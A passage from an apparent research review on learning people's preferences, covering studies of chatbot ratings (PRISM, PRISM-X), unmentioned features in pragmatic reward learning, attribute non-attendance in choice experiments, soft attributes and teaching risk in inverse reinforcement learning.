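### Comparing replies to the same message

Chen and colleagues measured twelve features of each reply, including seven designed to match the seven attributes. For "factual and informative", they counted numbers and capitalised words (other than the first word of a sentence) per 100 words. For "helpful and relevant", they used software to estimate how close the reply was in meaning to the participant's message. The other five features, which had no counterpart in the survey, were length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or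 disclaimers such as "as an AI".

Comparing all the long replies in the dataset with all the short ones could give the wrong answer. Suppose a person rates two replies about a recipe, of 40 and 60 words, at 70 and 80, and two replies about abortion, of 60 and 80 words, at 30 and 40. In each conversation, the longer reply scores 10 points more. But across all four replies, longer ones tend to have lower ratings because they came up in the conversation the person liked less.

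To avoid this, Chen and colleagues compared only replies to the same message that the same person had rated, so differences between generous and harsh raters, or between easy and difficult requests, don't affect the comparison. They also adjusted for which model wrote each reply and where it appeared on the screen. Without the adjustment for model, length could appear to raise ratings just because some models write replies that are both long and good.

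Longer replies may contain more useful content, and nobody varied length while holding the content fixed. The results therefore show an association between length and ratings, but don't show that padding a reply would raise its rating.

### Length had the strongest association with ratings

A reply that was one standard deviation longer than others to the same message scored 5.56 points higher, the largest difference among the twelve features. (The researchers used the logarithm of the word count, so going from 30 to 60 words counts as much as going from 60 to 120.) Closeness to the participant's message came next, at 3.69 points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.93 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.14 fewer. The safety measure, a count of cautionary phrases, had almost no association with ratings (0.05).

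These effects are modest. In the median conversation, the highest-rated reply scored 52 points above the lowest. Which model wrote the reply and where it appeared on the screen together explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this only to 25.6%.

The result for length is striking because Kirk and colleagues tried to keep length from affecting the ratings by telling the models to write no more than 50 words. The median reply still had 57 words. The limit also makes the result harder to apply to current systems. If most replies are too short, it is sensible to prefer 70 words to 40, but that preference may disappear or reverse between 400 and 700 words.

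*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later found the same association with newer models. The PRISM participants were invited back in September 2025, and 530 of them compared four new systems. Each additional 100 characters in a system's first reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. With four otherwise evenly matched replies, an extra 100 characters would raise one reply's chance from 25% to about 34%. These replies were also short, averaging 262 to 355 characters depending on the system.

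*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) found a similar pattern in BeaverTails, another dataset of people's choices between replies. Language models described the kind of person who would prefer each reply. Words such as "meticulous" were typical of the descriptions for chosen replies, and words such as "concise" were typical of those for rejected replies.

### What people's stated priorities predicted

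Almost everyone in PRISM said that factual and helpful replies were important, with averages of 89 and 90 out of 100. Chen and colleagues therefore worked mainly with relative priorities, meaning how far a person placed each attribute above or below their own average. They let the weight of each text measure depend on the matching priority:

weight of measure k for person i = b(k) + g(k) · s(i, k)

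Here b(k) is the weight for someone with an average priority, s(i, k) is the person's relative priority for the attribute, and g(k) is the extra weight that comes with a higher priority. If people who say they care about facts reward replies with more numbers and names, g(k) will be positive for that measure.

The seven values of g(k) averaged 0.09 rating points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25, so the average was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers also shuffled the priorities among participants at random 1,000 times, and the true priorities did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. The best sign of a link was that people who gave helpfulness a higher absolute rating put more weight on closeness to their message, and this held after correction for the number of tests.

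Chen and colleagues then replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. They averaged the ratings that half of the participants gave each model's replies on each attribute, then tested whether the other half's priorities predicted which models those people rated highly. The average g(k) was 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the text measures in the same kind of analysis. For example, people who gave facts a high priority tended to give relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found factual.

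Differences in the models' general quality can't explain the whole result. People who found a model factual usually found it helpful and well-written too, and the seven sets of averages had a mean correlation of 0.92. But when the researchers paired each priority with the averages for a different attribute, the mean of g(k) fell to −0.06. When they removed general quality from the averages, it was 0.29, which is smaller but still clearly above zero.

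Averaging may also have given the perceptions an unfair advantage. An average over many people contains less random error than a crude count of words in one reply, which alone could make a link easier to detect. As a compromise, Chen and colleagues combined all twelve text features, weighted to predict how people perceived each attribute. This combination gave 0.42, but the data were too noisy to distinguish it reliably from either of the other figures.

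The text measures were poor proxies for the qualities people rated. The count of numbers and names had almost no relation to whether people found a reply factual and informative (a standardised association of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect match). Length had a stronger association, at 0.09. Lists and headings were the best predictor of perceived helpfulness, though still a weak one. If a learner used these text measures as its features, they would therefore be a poor match for the qualities its users had in mind, even before it asked them anything.

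### Reasons describe impressions

People's reasons for a particular choice followed the same pattern. When a reply scored higher than its rivals on the text measure for an attribute, participants were hardly more likely to give that attribute as a reason (0.03). Their reasons were much more closely associated with how they rated the reply on that attribute (0.55). Someone who gave "creative" as a reason had usually rated the reply as creative in particular, and their ratings of its other attributes added little to the prediction, so the association did not just reflect a general tendency to praise the chosen reply.

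The 0.55 figure calls for some caution because participants answered the two questions together, and both were similarly worded and about the same reply. They may have tried to be consistent, or they may have come up with both answers after making their choice. The figure shows that people's reasons agree with the impressions they report, but those impressions may not have caused the choice.

Even so, the results suggest that people have some insight into their own preferences. Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue and gets two replies, one of which is longer because it explains how air scatters light. The person prefers that reply and calls it "factual and informative". This can be a truthful report of their impression, even though the reply's length helped create it. "It was informative" and "it was longer" then describe the same cause. A learning system that takes "factual" to mean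 containing many numbers and names will still draw the wrong conclusion, but because it misinterprets the word.

This differs from the stocking experiment, where a pair's position on the table was unrelated to its quality. Longer responses often do contain more information, and the survey statement covered both "factual" and "informative". The participants also didn't deny that length had influenced them, since the survey had no question about it.

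#### An honest impression can still be wrong

People can also form a mistaken impression of a reply and then report it faithfully. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this by instructing language models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, then asking crowdworkers to mark errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample of the replies themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the reply sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in the cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious replies.

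Assertiveness also correlated with people's ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. It is unclear which influenced the other, because people may also see a reply as more assertive when it is good. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, so the replies differed in more than tone.

In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers replies that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch made the replies irrelevant but no less factual, yet the crowdworkers marked them down for factual errors and for contradicting themselves. As in the experiment with the college teacher, an overall impression seems to have influenced judgements of the separate attributes.

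More recent evidence suggests that an assertive style matters less to ratings than the 0.68 implies. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used a language model to score replies on four traits from 1 to 10, then estimated how each trait was associated with people's ratings, holding the other traits and reply length constant. Each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.88 points higher, compared with 2.25 for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 1.11 for behaving like a friend. Opinionatedness, or taking a clear position instead of hedging, had no detectable association with ratings and only a small one with which system people ranked first.

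This does not overturn the finding about missed errors, because a reply can state false facts confidently without taking a position on anything, and PRISM-X did not measure whether participants noticed mistakes. But it adds flattery to the influences that a list of reasons may leave out. None of PRISM's seven reasons covers flattery, so someone who preferred a reply because it flattered them might well have chosen "helpful".

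### Requests about length were more informative

Participants in PRISM could also comment on each conversation in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched these comments for requests about length and found that 24% of people asked at least once for longer or more detailed replies, and 7% for shorter ones. These are underestimates, because the search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. Replies were held to around 50 words, which probably explains why more people wanted extra detail. Some participants therefore knew that length mattered to them and said so when they could comment freely.

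People who had asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave less weight to length in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. The researchers estimate that one additional request for brevity among five other conversations goes with a drop of about 1.2 points in a person's weight on length, from an average of 5.56. The association remained when they used only requests from earlier conversations, so people were not just describing ratings they had already given. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict their weight on length.

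Requests about length were a surprising exception, as they did not predict how much weight the person gave to length in the same conversation. Chen and colleagues don't explain this. Some requests may have been reactions to later replies, or complaints that all the replies were too short, which wouldn't explain why the person preferred one to another. This matters for feature queries, which ask about the choice a person has just made. A comment such as "too long" may be better evidence of someone's lasting taste than of what decided that choice.

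Requests such as "shorter" may also have worked better than priorities because the researchers could measure length accurately. Chen and colleagues propose a fairer comparison in which researchers ask the same people about abstract and concrete attributes before showing them any replies, then vary both kinds of attribute independently.

### Does any of this help to predict the next choice?

A learning system collects people's reasons to better predict their preferences, so Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information improved those predictions. They started with a model that used the same weights for everyone, which correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time in conversations it had not seen. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

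| Information added | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Stated priorities, combined with others' perceptions of each model | 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Reasons from other conversations | −0.17 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other ratings | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
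| Comments about length, formatting and refusals in other conversations | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| No personal information, but a more flexible shared model | 1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The comments gave the only personal improvement with an interval above zero, but it was only about one extra correct prediction in 770. The researchers tried twelve additions and did not correct these intervals for multiple comparisons, so the gain may be due to chance. A better model of what people in general like helped far more.

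People differed in how much they rewarded length, so a lack of individual differences does not explain the poor results. Chen and colleagues estimate that people's weights on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17, in units of each person's own spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would tend to prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar replies.

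It is hard to identify those people from about six conversations each, whereas Morris and colleagues had 100 choices from each person. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights twice, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. Simulated participants with stable preferences of the estimated size produced correlations almost as low. With so little data, even an accurate report of someone's weights would be hard to recognise as accurate.

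#### Models tuned to individuals

PRISM-X was a more direct test of personalisation, because the returning participants talked to systems trained on their own earlier ratings. One system learned from everyone's ratings, and another also learned a short code for each person. A third received a written description of the person in its instructions. The fourth was the original Llama 3.1, with no further training.

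After one reply from each system, participants chose the individually tuned system 31.8% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28.5%, the original model 22.0%, and the one with written descriptions 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the individually tuned system only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the one trained on everyone's ratings.

Reply length may again explain the last figure, which otherwise looks like evidence against using what people say about themselves. Some of the descriptions covered only demographics, while others also summarised the person's stated preferences and past conversations. Systems given either kind wrote the shortest replies, and when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the disadvantage in people's choices and rankings largely disappeared. They also warn that they used fairly small models and did not optimise the instructions, so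 written descriptions may work better in leading systems.

The study makes it less likely that statements and ratings disagree because people keep changing their minds. When participants were shown the description of an ideal AI system that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But few people would reject their own words, and 46.8% edited the description when offered the chance, though the edits were usually small.

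#### Readers and their literary tastes

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) collected more choices per person, but from fewer people. They asked 60 readers about their habits and tastes, including how much they valued qualities such as an original style or rich characters. Each reader then chose the extract they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary extracts. The best model trained only on a reader's own choices predicted that reader's other choices with 75.8% accuracy. The best model that used survey answers reached about 62% for readers whose other choices were in its training data, and 63% for new readers.

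The real gap is probably much smaller. Chung and colleagues saved the more accurate model at several stages of training and reported the stage that did best on the test pairs. Each test had only ten pairs, so picking the best of several scores could raise the result considerably by luck. A simpler model of individual choices, which was not selected this way, was right about 62% of the time, no better than the model that used the survey. But the survey-based model also learned tastes that all the readers shared, so its accuracy did not come entirely from the survey answers.

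Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed important tastes, that 60 people may be too few to learn from, or that stated tastes may conflict with actual choices. Another reason to expect a weak match between stated tastes and choices is that the survey asked how much readers valued a gripping plot, but each extract was only about 150 words, too short for much of a plot. Choices did sometimes match stated tastes that a short passage could reflect. For example, all nine members of one group with similar choices had said they enjoyed crime, mystery or thrillers, and that group tended to choose the more suspenseful extracts.

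## What happens when the decisive feature goes unmentioned?

Many PRISM participants never mentioned reply length, although it was more strongly associated with their ratings than any other feature the researchers measured. A learning system that asks for reasons therefore needs a rule for interpreting the features a person leaves out. It can treat the omission as evidence that a feature did not matter, so that explaining a choice by colour implies that size and smell were irrelevant. Or it can draw no conclusion from the omission, because people leave things out for many reasons.

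The right reading depends on how often people fail to mention a feature that did affect their choice. By Bayes' rule, an omission multiplies the odds that the feature was irrelevant by

P(unmentioned, if irrelevant) / P(unmentioned, if relevant)

Suppose people mention an irrelevant feature 10% of the time. If they mention relevant features 80% of the time, silence about a feature multiplies the odds that it is irrelevant by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, which makes silence fairly good evidence. If they mention relevant features only 20% of the time, the factor is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, and silence is almost no evidence. A learner that treats silence as proof of irrelevance in effect assumes that people always mention relevant features, while one that ignores silence assumes that they mention relevant and irrelevant features equally often.

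What an omission implies also depends on how the question is worded. When people can name only one feature, as in the driving study, their silence about the others implies at most that those contributed less. Silence can suggest that a feature was irrelevant only when the question asks for everything that mattered.

### Why people leave features out

Some features seem too obvious to mention. A person choosing between two mushrooms may praise the colour of one without mentioning that the other smelled rotten, because they assume nobody would eat a rotten mushroom. Features that people take for granted can have very large weights, so a learning system makes an especially bad mistake if it treats them as irrelevant.

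People also have no reason to mention a feature that did not differ between the options, however much they care about it. Alice, the designer of the flight-shopping assistant, left out overnight flights for a similar reason.

Some other influences go unnoticed, as position did with the shoppers who judged the stockings. Sometimes a person notices the feature but can't report it because it isn't on the list of answers. PRISM's list, for example, didn't include length or flattery.

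### Turning silence into training data

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, treat a person's failure to mention a feature as a sign that it is irrelevant. They argue that a forager who explains a preference for one mushroom over another by its colour and shape implies that weight did not matter, and that the choice would be the same if the two mushrooms' weights were swapped. The inference is pragmatic because it relies on the speaker's decision to say one thing and not another.

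Their method collects two kinds of extra information. It asks people to compare the options one feature at a time, with questions such as whether they prefer the colour of mushroom A or mushroom B. The learner then looks for the reward function with the lowest *loss*, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the answers:

loss = (1 − β) · (loss on whole options) + β · (loss on single features)

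Both parts use the choice formula from the driving study, with the rationality coefficient set to 1. For a whole option, the learner compares total rewards. For a single feature, it compares only the rewards it assigns to that feature's two values. β sets the balance between the two parts, and 0.5 consistently worked best.

The part of the method described so far asks the person about each feature, so it doesn't depend on what they leave out. In the other part, people describe in their own words which features were important to their choice, and the learner treats every feature they don't mention as irrelevant to that comparison. It then makes new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features between the two options, and keeps the person's original choice as the label.

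Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two options that have the values (0, 1) and (10, 2). The person prefers the first option and says that the first feature decided it, perhaps because it measures poison. The learner then swaps the two options' values for the other feature and adds a comparison between (0, 2) and (10, 1), with the less poisonous option again preferred. With k unmentioned features, one answer yields up to 2^k − 1 new comparisons.

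Peng and colleagues also considered giving the unmentioned features any possible value, including values that neither option had. That would assume the features are irrelevant in general. They instead swapped only the values in the pair, which assumes the features are irrelevant in this context and for these values. They describe this approach as more cautious.

Swapping is safer when two mushrooms smell the same, because exchanging identical values changes nothing and the learner draws no conclusion about smell. The bolder version would create pairs with different smells and train the learner to ignore the difference. But swapping gives no protection when the smells did differ and the person left smell unmentioned because they took it for granted or overlooked its influence.

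The obvious safeguard is to ask people which features were irrelevant. Peng and colleagues decided against this, partly because there could be many such features and partly because they considered the question redundant, though it is redundant only if people reliably mention every feature that matters.

### Mushrooms, flights and borrowed preferences

In the first test, simulated users chose between mushrooms that varied in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The researchers created reward functions in which one, three or all six features counted. For every question, the simulated users answered correctly and named exactly the relevant features.

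The full method learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than a learner that saw only choices, and each of its two parts also helped on its own. The advantage was greatest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of possible swaps. A user who names one feature out of six gives the learner up to 31 extra comparisons. Naming three gives it up to 7, and naming all six gives it none.

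These users never omitted a relevant feature, so the test measured how much it helps to treat unmentioned features as irrelevant when they always are. It could not measure how much harm that assumption does when it is false.

The second test used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study of flight booking. The flights had eight features, and a typical description was "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to convert each description into a list of relevant features. Over 20 reward functions, the method again learned faster with the descriptions than from choices alone. The descriptions were messy and GPT-4 could misread them, so the method evidently tolerates some error. But the writers were describing reward functions that the earlier study's researchers had generated at random, not their own taste in flights.

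The same limitation applies to the study in which 36 people judged mushrooms. Peng and colleagues trained the participants to calculate each mushroom's tastiness from a reward function. Each participant then answered 30 questions, five for each of six functions, which they could refer to while answering. One group of 12 only chose between mushrooms, another also compared individual features, and the last also described the important features. The learner did best with the last group's answers, especially when few features mattered.

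Participants had the reward function in front of them, so they could look up which features mattered. The study shows that people can apply a rule and report what is in it, but it did not test whether they know which features drive their own preferences. It also removed most of the reasons people leave a feature out, since a feature with a printed weight is hard to overlook or take for granted.

The results on effort are also less clear than they seem. Participants who compared individual features took longer and found the task harder than those who only chose between mushrooms. Those who compared features and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase on either measure. Peng and colleagues conclude that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them, but the participants who wrote descriptions did both, which is more work. With only 12 people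 in each group, the difference may reflect who happened to be in which group.

### One omission, copied sixteen times

Suppose a person's true reward is colour plus three times smell, and the other four features have no weight. They prefer mushroom A, which is one unit better than mushroom B on all six features. Its advantage in true reward is 1 + 3 = 4, and smell is the decisive feature because it contributes 3 of those 4 units. When asked to tell the learner what was important, the person mentions only colour.

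The learner treats texture, shape, height, weight and smell as irrelevant and swaps them between the two mushrooms in every combination, which gives 31 new comparisons. In 16 of these, the smells are swapped, so mushroom A is one unit better on colour but one unit worse on smell, and its true reward is 2 units lower than B's. The person would choose B, but the learner still labels A as their choice.

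| Comparisons | Number | True advantage of A | Label "A preferred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | Correct |
| New, smell not swapped | 15 | 4 | Correct |
| New, smell swapped | 16 | −2 | Wrong |

In all 32 comparisons, A has the better colour, and in exactly half of them it also has the better smell. Since the label is always A, the weight on smell that best fits the data is zero. The learned reward function therefore depends only on colour, and a forager that followed it would accept any smell for a slightly better colour.

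The copies also make the learner far too confident. Suppose it is comparing the true reward with one that gives colour a weight of 1 and everything else 0. On the original choice alone, the true reward fits slightly better, because it gives that choice a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.73. When all 32 comparisons count as separate evidence, as they do in the loss, the colour-only reward fits better by a factor of about 36 billion. The feature formula from the driving study, with both coefficients at 1, would also mislead the learner, but the answer "colour" would favour the colour-only reward by only about 3.5 to 1.

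Asking about individual features only partly solves the problem. The person would say that they prefer A's smell, and the learner would correctly learn which smells they like. But in Peng and colleagues' model, a separate weight sets how much smell counts towards the total, and the mislabelled copies push that weight towards zero. Later answers that mention smell would raise it again, so the final weight depends on how often the person leaves smell out. Occasional omissions may do little damage, but a person who takes smell for granted will leave it out every time.

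### Attributes that people say they ignored

Economists have studied a closely related question with *choice experiments*, surveys much like the home and school studies, in which the attributes usually include a price. Many researchers infer weights from the choices and also ask people afterwards which attributes they ignored. Saying "I ignored the price" is a stronger statement than not mentioning it, so if people give weight even to attributes they say they ignored, not mentioning an attribute should be even weaker evidence that it had no weight.

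People often seem to ignore attributes. *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) cites a review of 32 articles in which an average of 47% of respondents considered every attribute, though the figure ranged from 6% to 100%. An unmentioned feature may therefore have been irrelevant, but people's own statements are a poor guide to whether it was.

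Hess and Hensher (2010), in *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, analysed the choices of 205 people in Sydney. Each chose 16 times between their current driving route and two hypothetical ones. The routes differed in time spent in free-flowing and in slow traffic, how much the journey time varied, running cost and toll. At the end, people marked any attributes they had ignored throughout.

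Researchers often use such answers to set the weight of an ignored attribute to zero. Hess and Hensher instead estimated a separate weight for the people who said they had ignored it. If they had really ignored it, that weight should be zero. The table gives average weights from a model that allows weights to vary between people. The averages are negative because people dislike delay and expense.

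| Attribute | Share who said they ignored it | Average weight, other people | Average weight, people who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing time | 13% | −0.146 | −0.138 |
| Slow time | 16% | −0.168 | −0.098 |
| Running cost | 29% | −0.687 | −0.338 |
| Toll | 9% | −0.915 | −0.337 |
| Variability | 30% | −0.031 | −0.029 |

All five weights in the last column differ significantly from zero. For slow time, running cost and tolls, people who said they had ignored the attribute gave it between 37% and 59% of the weight that others did, so their claims contained some information. For free-flowing time and variability, the two groups' weights did not differ significantly.

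Hess and Hensher also used each person's choices to estimate which attributes that person had ignored. They counted an attribute as ignored if the uncertainty in its estimated weight was more than twice the size of the weight. The estimates often disagreed with what people said. By this criterion, none of the 32 people who said they had ignored slow time had done so, and only one of the 18 who said they had ignored tolls had.

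Across the five attributes combined, people said they had ignored an attribute in 33 of the 112 cases (29%) where their choices suggested they had ignored it, and in 163 of the 913 cases (18%) where their choices suggested they had used it. Such a statement should therefore multiply the odds that the attribute is irrelevant by roughly 1.65, which is far too little to justify setting its weight to zero.

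That figure is probably too pessimistic. Hess and Hensher call their threshold arbitrary, and 16 choices are few for estimating five weights. Errors in classifying people would make their statements look less informative than they are. The average weights in the table are firmer evidence because they do not depend on this classification.

A Swedish study of environmental policy supports the same conclusion. In *Dealing with ignored attributes in choice experiments*, Carlsson, Kataria and Lampi (2009) used three mail surveys, on the Baltic Sea, lakes and streams, and clean air. They found that between 52% and 69% of respondents had considered both the environmental attributes and the cost. According to Colombo, Hanley and Christie (2011), in *What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?*, the Swedish researchers tested whether an attribute's weight differed for people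 who claimed to have ignored it, and often found no significant difference.

A test that finds no difference does not show that the weights were equal. The environmental attributes that people most often said they had ignored were also always the ones they were willing to pay least for. Carlsson and colleagues conclude that respondents had given these attributes less weight rather than ignoring them.

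#### A better question gets a better answer

The question may be part of the problem, because neither "ignored" nor "not ignored" is accurate for someone who considered tolls only when they were high. Colombo and colleagues therefore let people say that they had considered an attribute always, sometimes or never. They analysed the answers of 441 people who attended workshops on British wildlife policy, watched a documentary and then made five choices among plans that differed in seven environmental benefits and a tax.

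"Sometimes" was the most common answer for five of the eight attributes, and no more than 15% of people answered "never" for any of them. When the researchers estimated separate weights for the three answers, people who had sometimes considered an attribute gave it less weight than those who always had. For people who answered "never", none of the weights differed significantly from zero. When the researchers combined "sometimes" with "never", most of the weights were significant, much as in the Sydney study.

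Colombo and colleagues conclude that people can accurately report what they ignored if the question allows for partial attention. But even the largest "never" group had only about 66 people making five choices each, so a modest weight could have gone undetected.

People also attend to different attributes from one choice to the next. Hoyos, Mariel and Meyerhoff (2010), in *Comparing the performance of different approaches to deal with attribute non-attendance*, describe a survey about wind farms that asked people after each of five choices which attributes they had ignored. Only a minority ignored the same attributes every time. This supports Peng and colleagues' decision to treat an unmentioned feature as irrelevant only to the comparison at hand.

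The reasons people give for ignoring an attribute also affect what a learner should conclude. According to *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, some respondents ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them, so a weight of zero is correct for them. Others ignored it as a kind of protest. A person who refuses to put a price on nature may disregard the tax in every choice but still care about money.

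### When silence is informative

If a person doesn't mention a feature, that is good evidence that it didn't matter to them, provided they would probably have mentioned it if it had. For that, the question must ask for every important feature, the person must have a way to report this one, and the options must have differed on it enough for the person to notice. The mushroom study met these conditions by supplying the reward function. When people explain their own preferences, the conditions are most likely to hold if they choose from a short table of familiar features, as in the studies of homes.

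Even then, the safer conclusion is that the feature had little influence on this comparison. A learner can moderately lower its estimate of the feature's weight, or use a prior that keeps the weight uncertain until it has seen more choices. If the options differ greatly on something the person hasn't mentioned, it can ask whether they considered that feature always, sometimes or never. Naming a feature can lead people to overstate its importance, but an explicit "never" is better evidence than silence. In the mushroom example, the person could also say that smell mattered before the learner drew 16 wrong comparisons from their answer.

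## What if the person's word does not match any feature the learner has?

A person can notice the feature that decided their preference, name it honestly and still mislead the learner, because the learner has to match their word to a feature it measures. This *vocabulary mismatch* takes three forms, and each needs a different fix.

In the first case, the person and the learner use the same word for different measurements. Suppose a car cruises at a steady high speed on drive A, while on drive B it is slower on average but accelerates hard from every junction. The passenger picks A and says speed decided it because B felt too fast. But the car's "speed" feature is average miles per hour, which is higher for A, so the learner infers that the passenger likes speed, the reverse of what they meant. The text measures in the PRISM analysis had a similar fault, since a count of numbers and names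 had almost no relation to what people perceived as factual.

One word may cover several features. An "aggressive" driver may follow the car ahead too closely, brake late, change lanes often or do all three. If the learner attaches the word to braking alone, a passenger who complains of aggression will get a car that brakes gently but still tailgates.

The learner may lack the feature altogether. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop until its owner, fearing a spill, pushes the arm aside. If the robot measures only the cup's angle and its height above the table, it has no feature for distance from the laptop, so any weight it changes in response to the push will be the wrong one.

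### The same word means different things to different people

A dictionary that gives each word its correct measurement solves the problem only if people mean the same thing by the word. In *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021) studied words that people often interpret differently. They collected terms that people had used spontaneously in conversations about films, such as "artsy", "predictable", "violent" and "light-hearted". They call these *soft attributes* because nobody can verify, to everyone's satisfaction, that a film has one, but it makes sense to say that one film has more of it than another.

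People can disagree about a soft attribute in two ways. They may rank films in the same order but draw the line in different places, so that one person's "violent" film is mild to another. Or they may disagree about the order itself, which Balog and colleagues expect for words such as "exciting" and "boring". Earlier researchers, using the example of a "safe" car, had suggested that such disagreements can arise because safety has several parts and people give them different importance. Those researchers tested their method only in simulations.

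A learner can cope with the first kind of disagreement by asking for comparisons ("Was this drive more aggressive than the last one?") instead of labels. The second kind is harder, because no single measurement can match two people who rank the options differently. Balog and colleagues built several methods for ranking films by an attribute, and the methods did significantly better on attributes that people agreed about.

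A fixed list of words can hide disagreement about what the words mean. Only 47% of the terms in the study appeared in the Tag Genome, a widely used collection of film labels. Many tagging systems show people the labels others have used, which makes the vocabulary more consistent but also encourages people to use the same label for different things. A menu of driving features could have the same effect. If two passengers both pick "safety", the learner gets the same answer from each, even if one is thinking of the truck ahead and the other of the edge of the road.

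Balog and colleagues therefore propose representing soft attributes as comparisons that hold for one person, such as "for this user, film A is more violent than film B". A car could do the same by asking its passenger which of two drives felt more aggressive, then finding the combination of measured features that best predicts the answers. The car would have to ask more questions than it would with a dictionary, and the method fails if none of its features is related to what the passenger means.

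### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) analyzes mathematically how much harm it can do when a learner sees different features from its teacher. In the paper's setting, the teacher demonstrates a task and the learner tries to imitate it. The true reward is a weighted sum of features that the teacher knows. The learner sees those features only through its *worldview*, a matrix A that turns the true features into the ones it observes. The matrix may drop some features or blend several into one number.

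Some differences between two options are invisible to such a learner, because the matrix turns them into zero. The *teaching risk* is the largest change in true reward that one unit of invisible difference can cause:

teaching risk = maximum of w · v, over all v with A v = 0 and length at most 1

Here w is the vector of true weights, rescaled to length 1, and v is a difference in the features. The risk is 0 if the learner misses nothing that affects the reward, and 1 if it misses everything that does.

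Suppose a passenger gives a weight of −2 to closeness to the car ahead and −0.5 to hard braking. When the weight vector is rescaled to a length of 1, the weights become −0.97 and −0.24. The risk depends on what the car can measure.

| What the car measures | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Closeness and braking, separately | 0 |
| Closeness only | 0.24 |
| One "aggression" score, the sum of the two | 0.51 |
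| Braking only | 0.97 |

A car with only the aggression score can't distinguish between two drives when one is a unit closer to the car ahead and a unit gentler on the brakes. The closer drive gives the passenger 1.5 units less reward. But for a passenger who dislikes closeness and braking equally, the same score has a teaching risk of zero, because any change that doesn't affect the score doesn't affect the reward either. A broad word such as "aggressive" is therefore harmless when the learner weights its parts in the same proportions as the person does.

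The teaching risk limits how badly a good imitator can do. Haug and colleagues prove that

difference in true reward < ε / σ + (teaching risk) · D

The left side is the gap between the teacher's performance and the learner's, with later steps counting for less. On the right, ε is an upper limit on how far the learner's behaviour differs from the teacher's on the features the learner can see, and σ adjusts for how much the worldview shrinks such differences. D is the greatest distance between any two possible behaviours, measured on the true features. As the imitation improves, the first term disappears, but the second remains no matter how many demonstrations the teacher gives.

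Haug and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five cells whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. The teacher demonstrates the best behaviour by going right and alternating between the last two cells. To the learner, this looks like leaving the middle and staying away, so it can imitate the teacher just as well by going left to the two worst cells. The teaching risk here is 1. The teacher can guarantee a better result with a worse demonstration, alternating between the middle cell and the one to its right. The learner can then match the teacher only by doing the same or by alternating between the middle cell and the one to its left, which loses much less reward than staying in the two worst cells.

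If the teaching risk is above zero, then under a technical assumption about the range of possible behaviours, the teacher's optimal behaviour looks suboptimal to the learner, whatever weights it gives its features. A learner that trusts its own features may therefore treat a sensible choice as a mistake. The smaller the teaching risk, the smaller this apparent mistake has to be.

In simulations with 100 features, the learner's performance varied less as the teaching risk fell. But learners with a fairly high risk often did well too, and Haug and colleagues call their own limit overly conservative. A high teaching risk means that a bad outcome is possible, but it is a poor measure of how likely that outcome is.

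They also tested a teacher that could add features to the learner's worldview one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the risk most. Over 100 simulated tasks with 70 features to choose from, this did significantly better than adding features at random. It did nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's performance with every possible addition.

A passenger could not use this procedure, because calculating teaching risk requires both the true weights, which nobody knows, and the learner's worldview. Teaching risk also doesn't account for the words people use. A car that measures both speed and acceleration may have a teaching risk of zero and still link "too fast" to the wrong one. Teaching risk therefore describes blended and missing features well, but not mislabelled ones.

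### Demonstrating a feature instead of naming it

The person can teach the learner a missing feature by demonstration. In Bobu and colleagues' method, the person never has to name the feature, so the learner has no word to misread.

1. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the robot calculates that its known features explain the push poorly.
2. The robot asks for *feature traces*. The person places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strong, and moves it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.
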